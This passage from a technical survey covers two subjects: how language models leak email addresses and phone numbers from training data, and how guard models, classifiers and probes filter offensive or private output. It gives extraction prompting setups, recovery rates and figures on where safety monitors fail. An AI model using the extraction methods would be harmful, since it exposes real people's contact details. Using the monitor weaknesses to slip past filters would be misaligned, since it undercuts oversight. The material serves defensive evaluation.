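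The reference setting is a mild test. GPT-Neo 1.3B produced 27 verified email addresses per run in that setting and 172 with a blank header, probably because a blank header looks like the start of the emails in its training data. Real opening words added little for email addresses but helped more with phone numbers. GPT-J produced 180 phone numbers per run with real openings and 76 with blank headers. With only three seeds per setting, many of the smaller differences could be noise.

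Makhlouf and colleagues also counted how often each detail occurred in the training data. An address in an email signature, for example, recurs in every message and every quoted reply.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% (3 of 1,806) | 1.4% (8 of 564) |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
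| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% (1,191 of 4,422) | 26.3% (375 of 1,425) |

These rates combine all 63 runs, so a detail counts as recovered if it appeared in any of the 315,000 outputs. A single user's chance of seeing a given address would be far lower.

The steep rise is some evidence of memorisation. An address that occurs once is as able to follow the first.last pattern as one that occurs fifty times, so a model that had learned only the pattern should recover both about equally often. This argument isn't conclusive for email addresses, because the model must generate a person's name before it can apply the pattern, and it generates frequent names more often. Phone numbers don't depend on names, yet their recovery rate rises almost as steeply.

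The low rates at the top of the table are mildly reassuring for a private person whose number appears on one web page. But they come from fairly small models and one unusual collection of emails, and the rates at every level would probably be higher for larger models.

### Hints in the prompt

A prefix probe helps the model much more than a blank header does, and the prefix can include part of the answer. Subramani and colleagues did not control for this when they found that the largest Pythia model they tested completed 13.6% of the details they probed for.

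They also scored near misses, using the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's output into the true detail:

score = 1 − (edits needed ÷ length of the true detail)

A partial match can be very weak evidence of memorisation. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the largest model's average score was 0.34, which Subramani and colleagues took as a sign that models memorise personal information heavily. But if the true address is anna@example.com and a model outputs ravi@example.com, four edits out of sixteen characters give a score of 0.75 for the wrong person's address. The model gave the correct area code for about 20% of phone numbers in the ordinary US format but the full number for only 3%, and a place name in the preceding text could be enough to suggest the area code.

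Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that exact matches can mislead too. (This is a separate paper from the one on diffusion language models.) They measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt. A program removes capitals, spaces and punctuation from both, finds the longest unbroken run of characters that they share, and divides:

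overlap = length of the longest shared run ÷ length of the detail

For an email address, it does this separately for the part before the @ sign and the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com". It then averages the two results, weighted by the length of each part.

Take an invented person, Marta Quill, whose address is marta.quill@larkfield.example. The prompt is "name: Marta Quill, email:", which becomes "namemartaquillemail".

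- **Before the @ sign:** all ten letters of "martaquill" are in the prompt, so the overlap is 10/10.
- **Domain:** the longest run that "larkfield" shares with the prompt is "ar", so the overlap is 2/9.
- **Whole address:** (10 + 2) ÷ (10 + 9) = 0.63.

If Marta used Gmail instead, the domain "gmail" would share "mail" with the word "email" in the prompt, so the overlap would be (10 + 4) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.93. If the address were mq47@larkfield.example, the overlap would be only (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 9) = 0.23. A model that wrote this last address after seeing only Marta's name would be unlikely to have guessed it.

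The measure misses some hints. For example, a name in Cyrillic script shares no characters with an address in Latin script, but a model might convert one to the other. However, the researchers found that in languages with non-Latin scripts, name prompts worked only when the name was in Latin letters.

### Recovery across 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual mGPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. Because the models' training data, a web collection called mC4, is public, the team could choose details that the models had definitely seen. They took nearly 49,000 samples in 32 languages, each linking one name to an email address and a phone number, and gave the models the 100 tokens before each detail.

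The largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%) exactly. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it didn't. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the recovery rate was nearly zero in every language. Many of the successful phone prompts contained a fax number or another extension that differed from the target number by only one or two digits.

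Prompts that gave only a name, or a name and one other detail, worked even less often. Of the 172 successes from the largest model, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them close to the person's name. The few phone numbers the models recovered this way were all in Russian, and each one's digits were part of the email address in the prompt.

High overlap doesn't rule out memorisation, since most people's addresses contain their names and a model may have memorised them anyway. The researchers therefore ran the same tests on 16,826 samples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the largest model recovered these addresses about as often as addresses it had been trained on, which is better evidence of guessing than the overlap scores alone. Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to estimate how much apparent memorisation of Wikipedia was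 really prediction.

"Nearly zero" still leaves a few cases. The detailed results for the largest model include a Belarusian email address with no overlap, an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish phone number with an overlap of 0.33. These are the most plausible examples of memorisation in the study.

### Comparing the two results

| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
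|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | mGPT, 13 billion parameters |
| Training data | The Pile, mainly English | mC4, many languages |
| Details tested | 483, checked by hand | Nearly 49,000 samples, selected by software |
| Prompt | Up to 80 preceding tokens | 100 preceding tokens, or a short prompt with a name |
| Email addresses recovered | 19.6% | 1.1% with preceding text |
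| Phone numbers recovered | 4.2%, with or without the country code | 0.2% with preceding text |
| Control for hints | None | Overlap limits and unseen details |

Most of the gap between 13.6% and nearly zero existed before researchers removed the hints. Without any control for overlap, Pythia already recovered email addresses about 18 times as often as mGPT did. The choice of samples may be part of the reason. Luo and colleagues wanted details that clearly belonged to one named person, while Subramani and colleagues accepted any genuine address, which could include those of organisations and mailing lists. Such addresses often recur across many documents, and repeated details leak most. The models and training data also differ, and neither paper separates these explanations.

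For Pythia, then, at most 13.6% can be attributed to memorisation on this test, and some of that may be guesswork. The comparison with unseen addresses strongly suggests that most of mGPT's successes were guesses, but that result can't be applied to Pythia without running the same comparison on it.

Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J on the Enron emails. It recovered 333 addresses, or 0.95%, from the preceding text. The average overlap was 0.77 for successes and 0.55 for failures, a much smaller difference than for mGPT. They attribute the overlap mainly to the names of people and organisations. Still, these averages are more consistent with memorisation than the mGPT results are.

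The blank headers contain no names, so their overlap with any particular address is close to zero, yet GPT-J produced 374 real Enron addresses per run from them. It may have written a name first and then derived the address from that name. This explanation is less plausible for the 76 real phone numbers it produced per run.

Luo and colleagues also tested prompts without personal hints, such as "Please list some personal email addresses." They found that only about 0.3% of the details that the 13-billion-parameter model produced were in the training data, and concluded that the risk was negligible. Many of the email addresses were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service". But that share included 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, though some of the phone numbers may have matched by chance because mC4 is so large. Even a low rate can produce many real numbers when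 a model generates hundreds of thousands of candidates.

Together, the results show that a model can reproduce real personal details, most often repeated ones, and that the raw recovery rate from a prefix probe can greatly overstate memorisation. They don't give a memorisation rate that applies to other models.

### When a guess is correct

Researchers disagree about whether a correct guess should count as a leak. Luo and colleagues say that it should not count as memorisation, and that counting it exaggerates the privacy risk. Anyone who knows a company's address format can write to its employees without a language model. A guess also calls for a different remedy, because deleting Marta Quill's web page from the training data won't stop a model from combining her name with a common email provider. Developers who try to edit memorised details out of a finished model may waste effort on details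 that the model never stored.

Makhlouf and colleagues count every verified detail as a leak because a real person's contact detail is exposed whether the model memorised it or guessed it. Marta receives the same unwanted messages in both cases. A chatbot can also make guessing much easier, since it can guess details for thousands of names in seconds, while a person would have to work through them one at a time.

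Both positions are reasonable because they suit different decisions. Developers need to know what the model memorised when they are deciding what to remove from the training data. Whether a detail came from that data matters much less when they are deciding whether to let a reply through, because they then need to know whether the reply exposes someone.

A test report can give both the number of real details disclosed and an estimate of how many were memorised. Suppose a model recovers 60 of 1,000 addresses from its training data, and 45 of 1,000 unseen addresses with similar overlap. All 60 people are exposed, but guesswork would account for about 45 of the recoveries, leaving roughly 15 that suggest memorisation, though the tester can't tell which 15.

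### Membership inference as a check

When testers can't search the training data, they sometimes use membership inference, which uses the model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in that data. The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it, and random guessing gives 50%.

Luo and colleagues tested eight methods for detecting whether a passage was in a model's training data, using about 24,500 passages in 25 languages, all containing email addresses. AUROC was mostly between 50% (chance level) and 60%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, when they set the threshold so that 1% of unseen passages were wrongly flagged as training data, the methods flagged only 1.3% to 1.7% of the actual training passages. On this evidence, the methods are almost useless for deciding whether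 a particular person's details were in the training data.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports much better results on an easier task. The researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the start of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations of each and kept the most probable one. About half of the kept continuations were exact copies of the training text. They then scored each one to separate the copies from the errors. Using the model's probability for the continuation as the score produced an AUROC of 83% to 88%, depending on how they had generated the text. The best method compared the continuation's probability with and without the original preceding text, and reached 88% to 91%.

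The tasks differ in what the method has to reject. Luo and colleagues compared real passages from inside and outside the training data. In the extraction test, the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, and it tended to assign them a lower probability than the true text. Comparing probabilities therefore helps a tester weed out invented details, but it doesn't reliably separate memorised details from good guesses. In the mGPT models, an address became more probable as its overlap with the prompt increased, whether or not it had been in the training data.

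Even on the easier task, the errors are large enough to matter. In one setting, 508 of the 1,000 continuations were correct. If the tester sets the threshold to accept 5% of the wrong continuations, the best method accepts about 208 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. About 89% of the accepted continuations are then correct, but the method rejects about 300 other correct ones. To keep 95% of the correct continuations, the tester would have to accept 42% of the wrong ones.

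The method does worse when genuine details are rare. Suppose the same error rates applied to GPT-Neo's 1,632 email-like strings and the 27 verified addresses were the only real ones. The strict threshold would then accept about 11 of the 27 and 80 of the others, so only 12% of the accepted addresses would be genuine.

Membership inference can also appear to work because the texts inside and outside the training data differ in wording. The paper describes earlier benchmarks in which the two sets of texts came from different periods, and a simple program could tell them apart almost perfectly from the words alone, without using the model. The researchers ran a similar program on their own data and got an AUROC of 64%, so differences in wording explain some of the methods' success but not most of it.

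They also tested phone numbers by training two small models further on Enron emails. They used 2,000 emails with phone numbers, each appearing one to five times, among 14,500 other emails. Given the text before a number, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in this training and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the rates were 44.8% and 94.4%. These are far higher than the 1.4% that Makhlouf and colleagues found for phone numbers that occurred once in the Pile. The two tests used different models and prompts, but models may well memorise more from a small, recent set of documents than from one page among billions. The researchers did not control for hints such as fax numbers, and the models may already have been trained on some of the Enron emails.

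The models' probabilities separated correct phone numbers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 91% in both cases. This check is mainly useful to outsiders, since a company that trains a model on its own documents can look the numbers up directly. Outsiders can use it only if the company's API gives them the token probabilities.

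## Filtering offensive output

Offensiveness, unlike the origin of a phone number, usually depends only on the conversation, so a filter can check for it before the customer sees the reply. The developer has to choose what kind of program to use as the filter, how much of the conversation to give it, when to run it, and what happens after it flags a reply.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter compares the reply with a list of banned words and flags any match. This takes almost no time, and anyone can see why a reply was flagged. But the filter can't distinguish a slur from a quotation of one, and it misses insults made of ordinary words. In Gehman and colleagues' experiment, blocking a list of bad words barely reduced GPT-2's toxic output.

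A trained classifier scores the text in a single pass, often with a separate score for each category of harm, and can be very fast because it generates no text. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that judged replies nearly as accurately as the best guard model in its comparison, with up to 16.6 times lower latency than guard models. Most classifiers need new labels and more training when the policy changes.

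A guard model writes a verdict on the conversation, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A developer who wants a score can calculate one from the probabilities that the model gave to the two verdicts:

score = Pr(unsafe) ÷ (Pr(unsafe) + Pr(safe))

Like other language-model judges, a guard that takes its policy from the prompt is easy to update but needs a lot of compute, especially if it writes out its reasoning first. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting. At 100 tokens per second, each item would take about 18 seconds, which is fine for reviewing old logs but far too slow for a live chat.

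A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise harmful text from a chatbot's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer of the model already produces as it processes each token. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a probe that reads several layers at every token and leaves the chatbot's own output unchanged. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time. A company that reaches a model only through an API can't install a probe, because it has no access to the internal activity.

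### Judging the reply with its prompt

Perez and colleagues found that a filter needs the prompt as well as the reply. But in most training data, unsafe replies follow harmful prompts, so a filter given both can score well by classifying the prompt and ignoring the reply.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) tests whether a filter judges only the prompt, using pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. Such a filter would give both replies the same label and so mislabel one in every pair. The paper's first model labelled both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. Nearly 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the model had seldom needed to detect harm that began partway through a reply.

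The team then generated 106,043 more replies, pairing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. One model wrote both answers in each pair so that differences in style wouldn't reveal the label. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. The team trained a copy of the first model on these replies, then averaged the copy's parameters with the original's. Across six public tests, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912 and detection improved. These results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the team had studied the first model's mistakes on those same tests when designing the new examples.

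Pairing safe replies with unsafe counterparts seems to have been essential. In an earlier attempt, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the model began to treat whole subjects as safe.

### Checking text as it streams

Most chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that needs the whole reply either runs after the user has seen the text or makes the user wait for it. If a model writes 40 tokens per second, holding back a 160-token reply until it is complete delays the first word by about four seconds.

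In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose checking the reply in chunks of roughly a sentence. While the guard model checks one chunk, the chatbot writes the next, and the customer sees only the chunks that have passed. The team estimated the delay for an average reply of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks that each take 36 milliseconds to check.

| When the guard runs | Checks | Added delay |
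|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole reply | 1 | 36 ms, after the model has finished |
| After each chunk, with the chatbot paused | 16 | 576 ms |
| After each chunk, while the chatbot writes the next | 16 | 36 ms |

The last figure holds for chatbots that write between 20 and 160 tokens per second. At 320, the chatbot writes faster than the guard can check, and the delay rises to about 103 ms. This method saves the customer time, but the guard still has to make 16 checks, so it saves computation only when a reply is unsafe and the chatbot can stop writing early.

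Some filters check every token. Lenin and colleagues' guard stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The first rule can catch a very short harmful answer, and the second catches a reply that gradually drifts into harm. When the guard handled 64 conversations at once, it averaged 0.37 ms per token. But each step took about 24 ms, so a chatbot writing more than about 42 tokens per second would get ahead of a guard that read one token per step.

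Unfinished text is harder to judge, since "People from that country are" could continue as an insult or as a remark about life expectancy. Checking a reply repeatedly also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each check had a 1% chance of flagging a harmless reply and the errors were independent, 16 checks would stop about 15% of harmless replies (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

Yu and colleagues found that some guards do very badly on partial text. On StreamSafe, the team's own test set, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard built for whole replies did well when it saw the full text. When guards checked the replies sentence by sentence, that version flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. The team's own guard, trained on partial replies, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies across five tests and caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences.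 It had an advantage on StreamSafe because its training examples came from the same collection. On WildGuardTest, an independent set, it caught 89% of unsafe replies within two sentences, compared with 53% for a version of Qwen3Guard built for streaming, with similar false positive rates.

Training a streaming filter usually requires labels that mark where the harm begins. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies with labels for individual tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids the need to mark the exact point by training a guard to forecast whether an unfinished reply will turn harmful. It reports that this guard detects harm better than a strong guard trained to find that point.

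### After a flag

When a filter flags a reply, the quickest response is to block it and show a stock refusal, but this leaves the user with no answer. The system can instead generate and check another draft, but this takes more computation and the new draft may be no better. If a prompt draws offensive replies half the time, two drafts in a row will both be offensive a quarter of the time.

If a reply is streamed, the system can stop it partway and add a safe ending, but the customer may already have read the start of an insult. Redaction works better for contact details than for abuse, because a sentence can still be insulting after the slur is removed.

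The system can also let the reply through and send the log to a reviewer. This adds no delay and lets staff find recurring faults, but it doesn't protect the customer who sees the reply. Ovalle and colleagues built their classifier for this kind of review. A developer can also choose a different threshold and action for each category of harm, which *PGuard* supports. For example, the system could block sexual harassment but only log mild swearing.

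### From moderation classifiers to guard models

Early moderation tools such as Perspective API were trained classifiers. Many developers built similar classifiers from language models such as BERT, which are designed to analyse text rather than write it. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), platforms are turning to larger language models as Perspective API's maker phases it out.

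These newer systems follow the approach of Meta's Llama Guard (2023), a language model that is instructed to judge a conversation against a list of risk categories and write a verdict. It can judge both prompts and replies. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3, a successor to Llama Guard, as a version of the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B with further training for moderation. WildGuard (2024) added a separate verdict on whether a reply is a refusal, because the same prompt can lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer.

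Qwen3Guard (2025) introduced a third label, "controversial", which developers can treat as safe or unsafe. One version of it scores every token. GPT-OSS-Safeguard (2025) and Mistral's Shieldstral (2026) let each developer supply a policy. Ovalle and colleagues, at the company Reflection, went back to a fixed policy. Their classifier learns 14 categories of harm during training and scores all of them in one pass, without reading a policy or writing any text. The other models they tested used 2 to 14 times as much computation per item.

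Researchers usually compare guards by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lenin and colleagues collected F1 scores for judging replies on six English tests. The table shows the scores for four of the tests and the average of all six.

| Guard (parameters) | HarmBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.5 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
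| WildGuard (7B) | 86.3 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 83.3 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 87.2 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 88.2 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 87.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | 96.4 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

Larger guards aren't reliably better. Llama Guard 4 has 15 times as many parameters as HaloGuard 2.0 and a much lower average. Guards with similar averages can also differ in ways that matter to a developer. HaloGuard 2.0 matches Qwen3Guard's average but misses 30% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest.

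A gap of one or two points between guards' scores probably means little, because the tests' labels are unreliable. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their model made on these tests. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to policy differences, with some errors in both groups. Ovalle and colleagues removed about 16% of the items from ten public test sets because two language models both flagged the labels as conflicting with the company's policy. Many guards then scored above 95% on several sets, which makes the best ones hard to tell apart.

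These tests cover many harms besides offensive language, including weapons and fraud. Ovalle and colleagues report separate results for hate and harassment on their own test, where each model could flag at most 5% of safe replies. Their classifier caught 56 of 59 hateful or harassing replies, and the next best caught 48. Adversaries can also disguise offensive text so that a classifier misses it, and ordinary test sets don't measure how well a filter handles this.

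F1 can also hide a high false positive rate. *Exstill* (2026), from the maker of a competing guard, compares guard models on 72,229 items from 21 public tests. On one measure of false positives, Llama Guard 4 had the lowest rate, flagging 6.8% of harmless items, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Llama Guard 4 was also much worse at detecting harmful items, but a developer whose customers rarely see abuse might still prefer it.

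### When offensive replies are rare

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is offensive, and that a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. For a million replies, the results are:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the outputs the filter blocks are offensive. Its F1 on this traffic is 15%, but on a test set that was half offensive, it would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 94%. A developer who chooses a filter by its published F1 may get more complaints than expected.

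Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also greatly reduce recall. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports how one guard performed on 105 harmful requests that a model had answered. With the threshold set so that the guard flagged 10% of ordinary conversations, it caught 68% of the harmful requests. At 1% it caught 24%, and at 0.1% it caught none. Two versions with further training caught 89% and 88% at the 1% setting, so the rates in the example are achievable on some tests. But at that setting they also flagged 9.4% and 4.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 0.4% for the original guard.

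Guard models that reason before giving a verdict are particularly hard to adjust. The reasoning usually makes one verdict almost certain, so their scores cluster near 0 and 1. Mistaken flags then have nearly the same scores as correct ones, and raising the threshold removes both. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash caught 87% of harmful replies when allowed to flag up to 10% of safe ones, but only 48% when the limit was 5%. Their own classifier, trained to produce graded scores, fell only from 97.5% to 93.2%.

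Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations. If an imperfect judge labels the sample, they also have to correct the measured rates for the judge's errors.

### Adding a second check

A slower, more accurate guard can check only the replies that the first filter flags. Suppose it confirms 90% of the offensive replies it sees and 10% of the harmless ones. This false-alarm rate is far higher than the first filter's 1%, but it is plausible because harmless replies that one filter wrongly flags are more likely than other harmless replies to be wrongly flagged by another.

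| | First filter only | With second check |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies blocked | 900 | 810 |
| Offensive replies missed | 100 | 190 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 8% | 45% |

The second check spares about 9,000 harmless replies but lets 90 more offensive ones through. It can't recover the 100 that the first filter missed, because it only checks replies that the first filter flagged. The developer could lower the first filter's threshold to catch more of them. If that raised the first filter's recall to 98% and its false positive rate to 5%, the two checks together would block 882 offensive replies and 4,995 harmless ones, so only 15% of the blocked replies would be offensive.

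Computation is less of a problem. In the original example, the second check runs on only 1.1% of replies, so even if it takes 100 times as much computation as the first, the total only about doubles. *PGuard* describes this arrangement, with a probe on all traffic and a separate reasoning guard for whatever the probe flags. If people did the second check at 30 seconds a reply, they would spend about 91 hours on the flagged replies from every million.

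### A test of input filtering and output review

Because a chatbot refuses some requests by itself, a developer can't predict how the whole system will behave from the filter's accuracy alone. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, therefore tested complete systems. The chatbot was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and the filter was Jev, a model that gives a probability in answer to a question the developer writes.

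The researchers used 720 harmful requests, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest, and 250 harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous. They compared the chatbot alone with two filtered versions. One blocked every request that Jev scored at 0.5 or higher. The other, tiered version blocked requests that scored at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. It let the chatbot answer the rest, but Jev checked those answers before release. The researchers also worked out what the tiered version would have done without this check.

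| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Input filter | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Tiered, without output check | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| Tiered, with output check | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

Jev checked 79 answers and blocked 13, of which 7 were harmful and 6 were safe. The tiered system correctly released an answer to "What is suicide?", which the input filter had blocked, but it withheld one about choking an opponent in judo. Jev received these answers without the questions, which may have made some of them harder to judge.

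Much of the difference between the two filtered systems came from their thresholds. When the researchers adjusted the input-filter system to refuse 4.0% of the harmless questions, it answered 4.6% of the harmful requests, fewer than the original tiered system. Adjusting the tiered system's thresholds as well lowered its rate to 3.9%. But when the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest, the two systems performed identically, and the best tiered setting didn't use the output check.

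The study gives no clear evidence that the second check was worth having. But it may be weak evidence about offensive replies, because its test sets contain harmful requests, many for help with violence or crime, rather than offensive text. An input filter can often recognise such a request, but it has much less information to use when an innocent message draws an insult, as 12.9% of safe messages did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

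The figures also count any answer that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it was harmful. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered chatbot's answers to harmful requests, 34 were harmful. Because all the harmless questions were chosen to sound dangerous, ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

### Predicting an unsafe reply

Input filters refuse many requests that the chatbot would have handled safely, for example by declining or giving a warning. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) introduces OutGuard, a probe designed to avoid these needless refusals. It uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the reply will be unsafe.

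The researchers collected replies from models that handle both images and text, and five language models voted on whether each reply was harmful. A refusal or a warning counted as safe even when the request was harmful. The researchers then trained a small classifier for each layer of the chatbot. Only the classifiers that did well on separate validation data were used, and they made the final decision by majority vote.

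On test data similar to the training data, with the chatbot LLaVA 1.6, OutGuard missed 5.5% of unsafe cases and wrongly stopped 7.5% of safe ones. The closest competitor, an existing probe that the researchers retrained on the same labels, missed 9.5% and wrongly stopped 11.2%. On unfamiliar data, OutGuard wrongly stopped 20.8% of safe cases, compared with 27.9% for the competitor.

XSTest was much harder. OutGuard refused 58% of its harmless questions with LLaVA and 63% with a second chatbot, Qwen 3.5. Every other method tested refused at least 71%, and some refused everything. XSTest contains only text, so the researchers added computer-generated images, which may have made the questions harder. Even so, a product that refused more than half of such questions would frustrate users.

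The decision took about 0.2 seconds on average, and the classifiers added 1.37 gigabytes to LLaVA's 13.16. Li and Zhan tested only models that accept images, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a text-only chatbot.

### Errors that fall unevenly

A filter with a low overall false positive rate can still block one group's language far more often than another's. Researchers first noticed this with dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The labels were part of the problem, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew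 its likely dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes disproportionate flagging of this dialect as a continuing problem.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to filter, because the same word can express solidarity or contempt. Chance and Chang tested Perspective API and eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' agreement with the majority label, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for a slur reclaimed within Black communities. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Its makers designed it for conversations with chatbots, and the posts were not requests to one. The finding still matters, because people ask chatbots to translate, summarise or edit this kind of writing.

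Quotation and counter-speech (speaking out against abuse) cause similar problems, as reports of hateful incidents did for Mendu and colleagues' classifier. A word list will flag any listed slur they contain, and a guard model may also flag it if its policy doesn't mention such uses.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters for training data and three guard models, using web sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The table shows the share of sentences flagged by a list of sexual words and by each guard model.

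| People mentioned | Word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western European | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central American | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The rates are so high because the table covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The differences between groups are worrying, but the audit didn't compare sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, so it can't show how much of each difference comes from the mention of a group and how much from the rest of the sentence. The sexual word list, for example, flagged nearly all the Central American sentences, so many of them may have come from pornography or sexual advertising.

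Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. These aren't general error rates, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to remove text from training data, where it may be reasonable to keep a sentence that a chatbot shouldn't say to a customer.

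How well a filter works also depends on the language. WildGuard's F1 for replies was 75.4 on the English WildGuardTest but 63.5 on PolyGuardPrompts, which has 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. Llama Guard 4 fell from 66.4 to 53.4, while Qwen3Guard, trained for 119 languages, fell only from 78.9 to 77.6. An average over 17 languages can hide a very poor result in one of them. Filters may do worse in languages with little training text, many of which aren't in the test.

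### Attempts to reduce uneven errors

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the policy. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of systems that could accept them. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 became better at recognising reclaimed use, but Llama 3 became worse. For ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the policy. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change could let through more real abuse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have fixed outputs, and the researchers couldn't adjust them this way.

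Telling annotators which dialect they are reading could improve the labels, as Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests, but a change in the labels doesn't by itself show that the resulting classifier is fairer. Paired examples could also help. HaloGuard 2.0's training included harmless uses of words such as "crack" and "coke", and the same approach could teach a filter to separate a quoted slur from an insult, though Lenin and colleagues didn't report results for dialects or reclaimed slurs.

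More training data has improved guard performance in other languages. Lenin and colleagues trained a second version of their guard on about a million conversations in 17 languages. It reached an F1 of 83.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard model. Part of the gain may come from extra training on examples based on the guard's mistakes in testing.

Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often each filter flags text about different groups, and consulting those groups about how text represents them. They didn't test whether either step reduces errors. A developer can measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each dialect, language and group before choosing a threshold. Text from rare groups needs to be sampled deliberately, because a random sample may contain too little of it to measure error rates reliably. If a dialect accounts for 1%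 of harmless replies, a random sample of 2,000 harmless replies will contain only about 20 in that dialect, and a filter with a 10% false positive rate would wrongly flag about two of them.

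## Filtering personal data from output

A filter for personal data has to find contact details in the reply and then decide whether the reply should contain them. Software finds them fairly well, but deciding is much harder because a pharmacy's phone number looks just like a private person's. Some personal details also belong in the reply, such as a user's own address when they ask for it at the top of a letter.

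### What each method reads

| Method | What it reads | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
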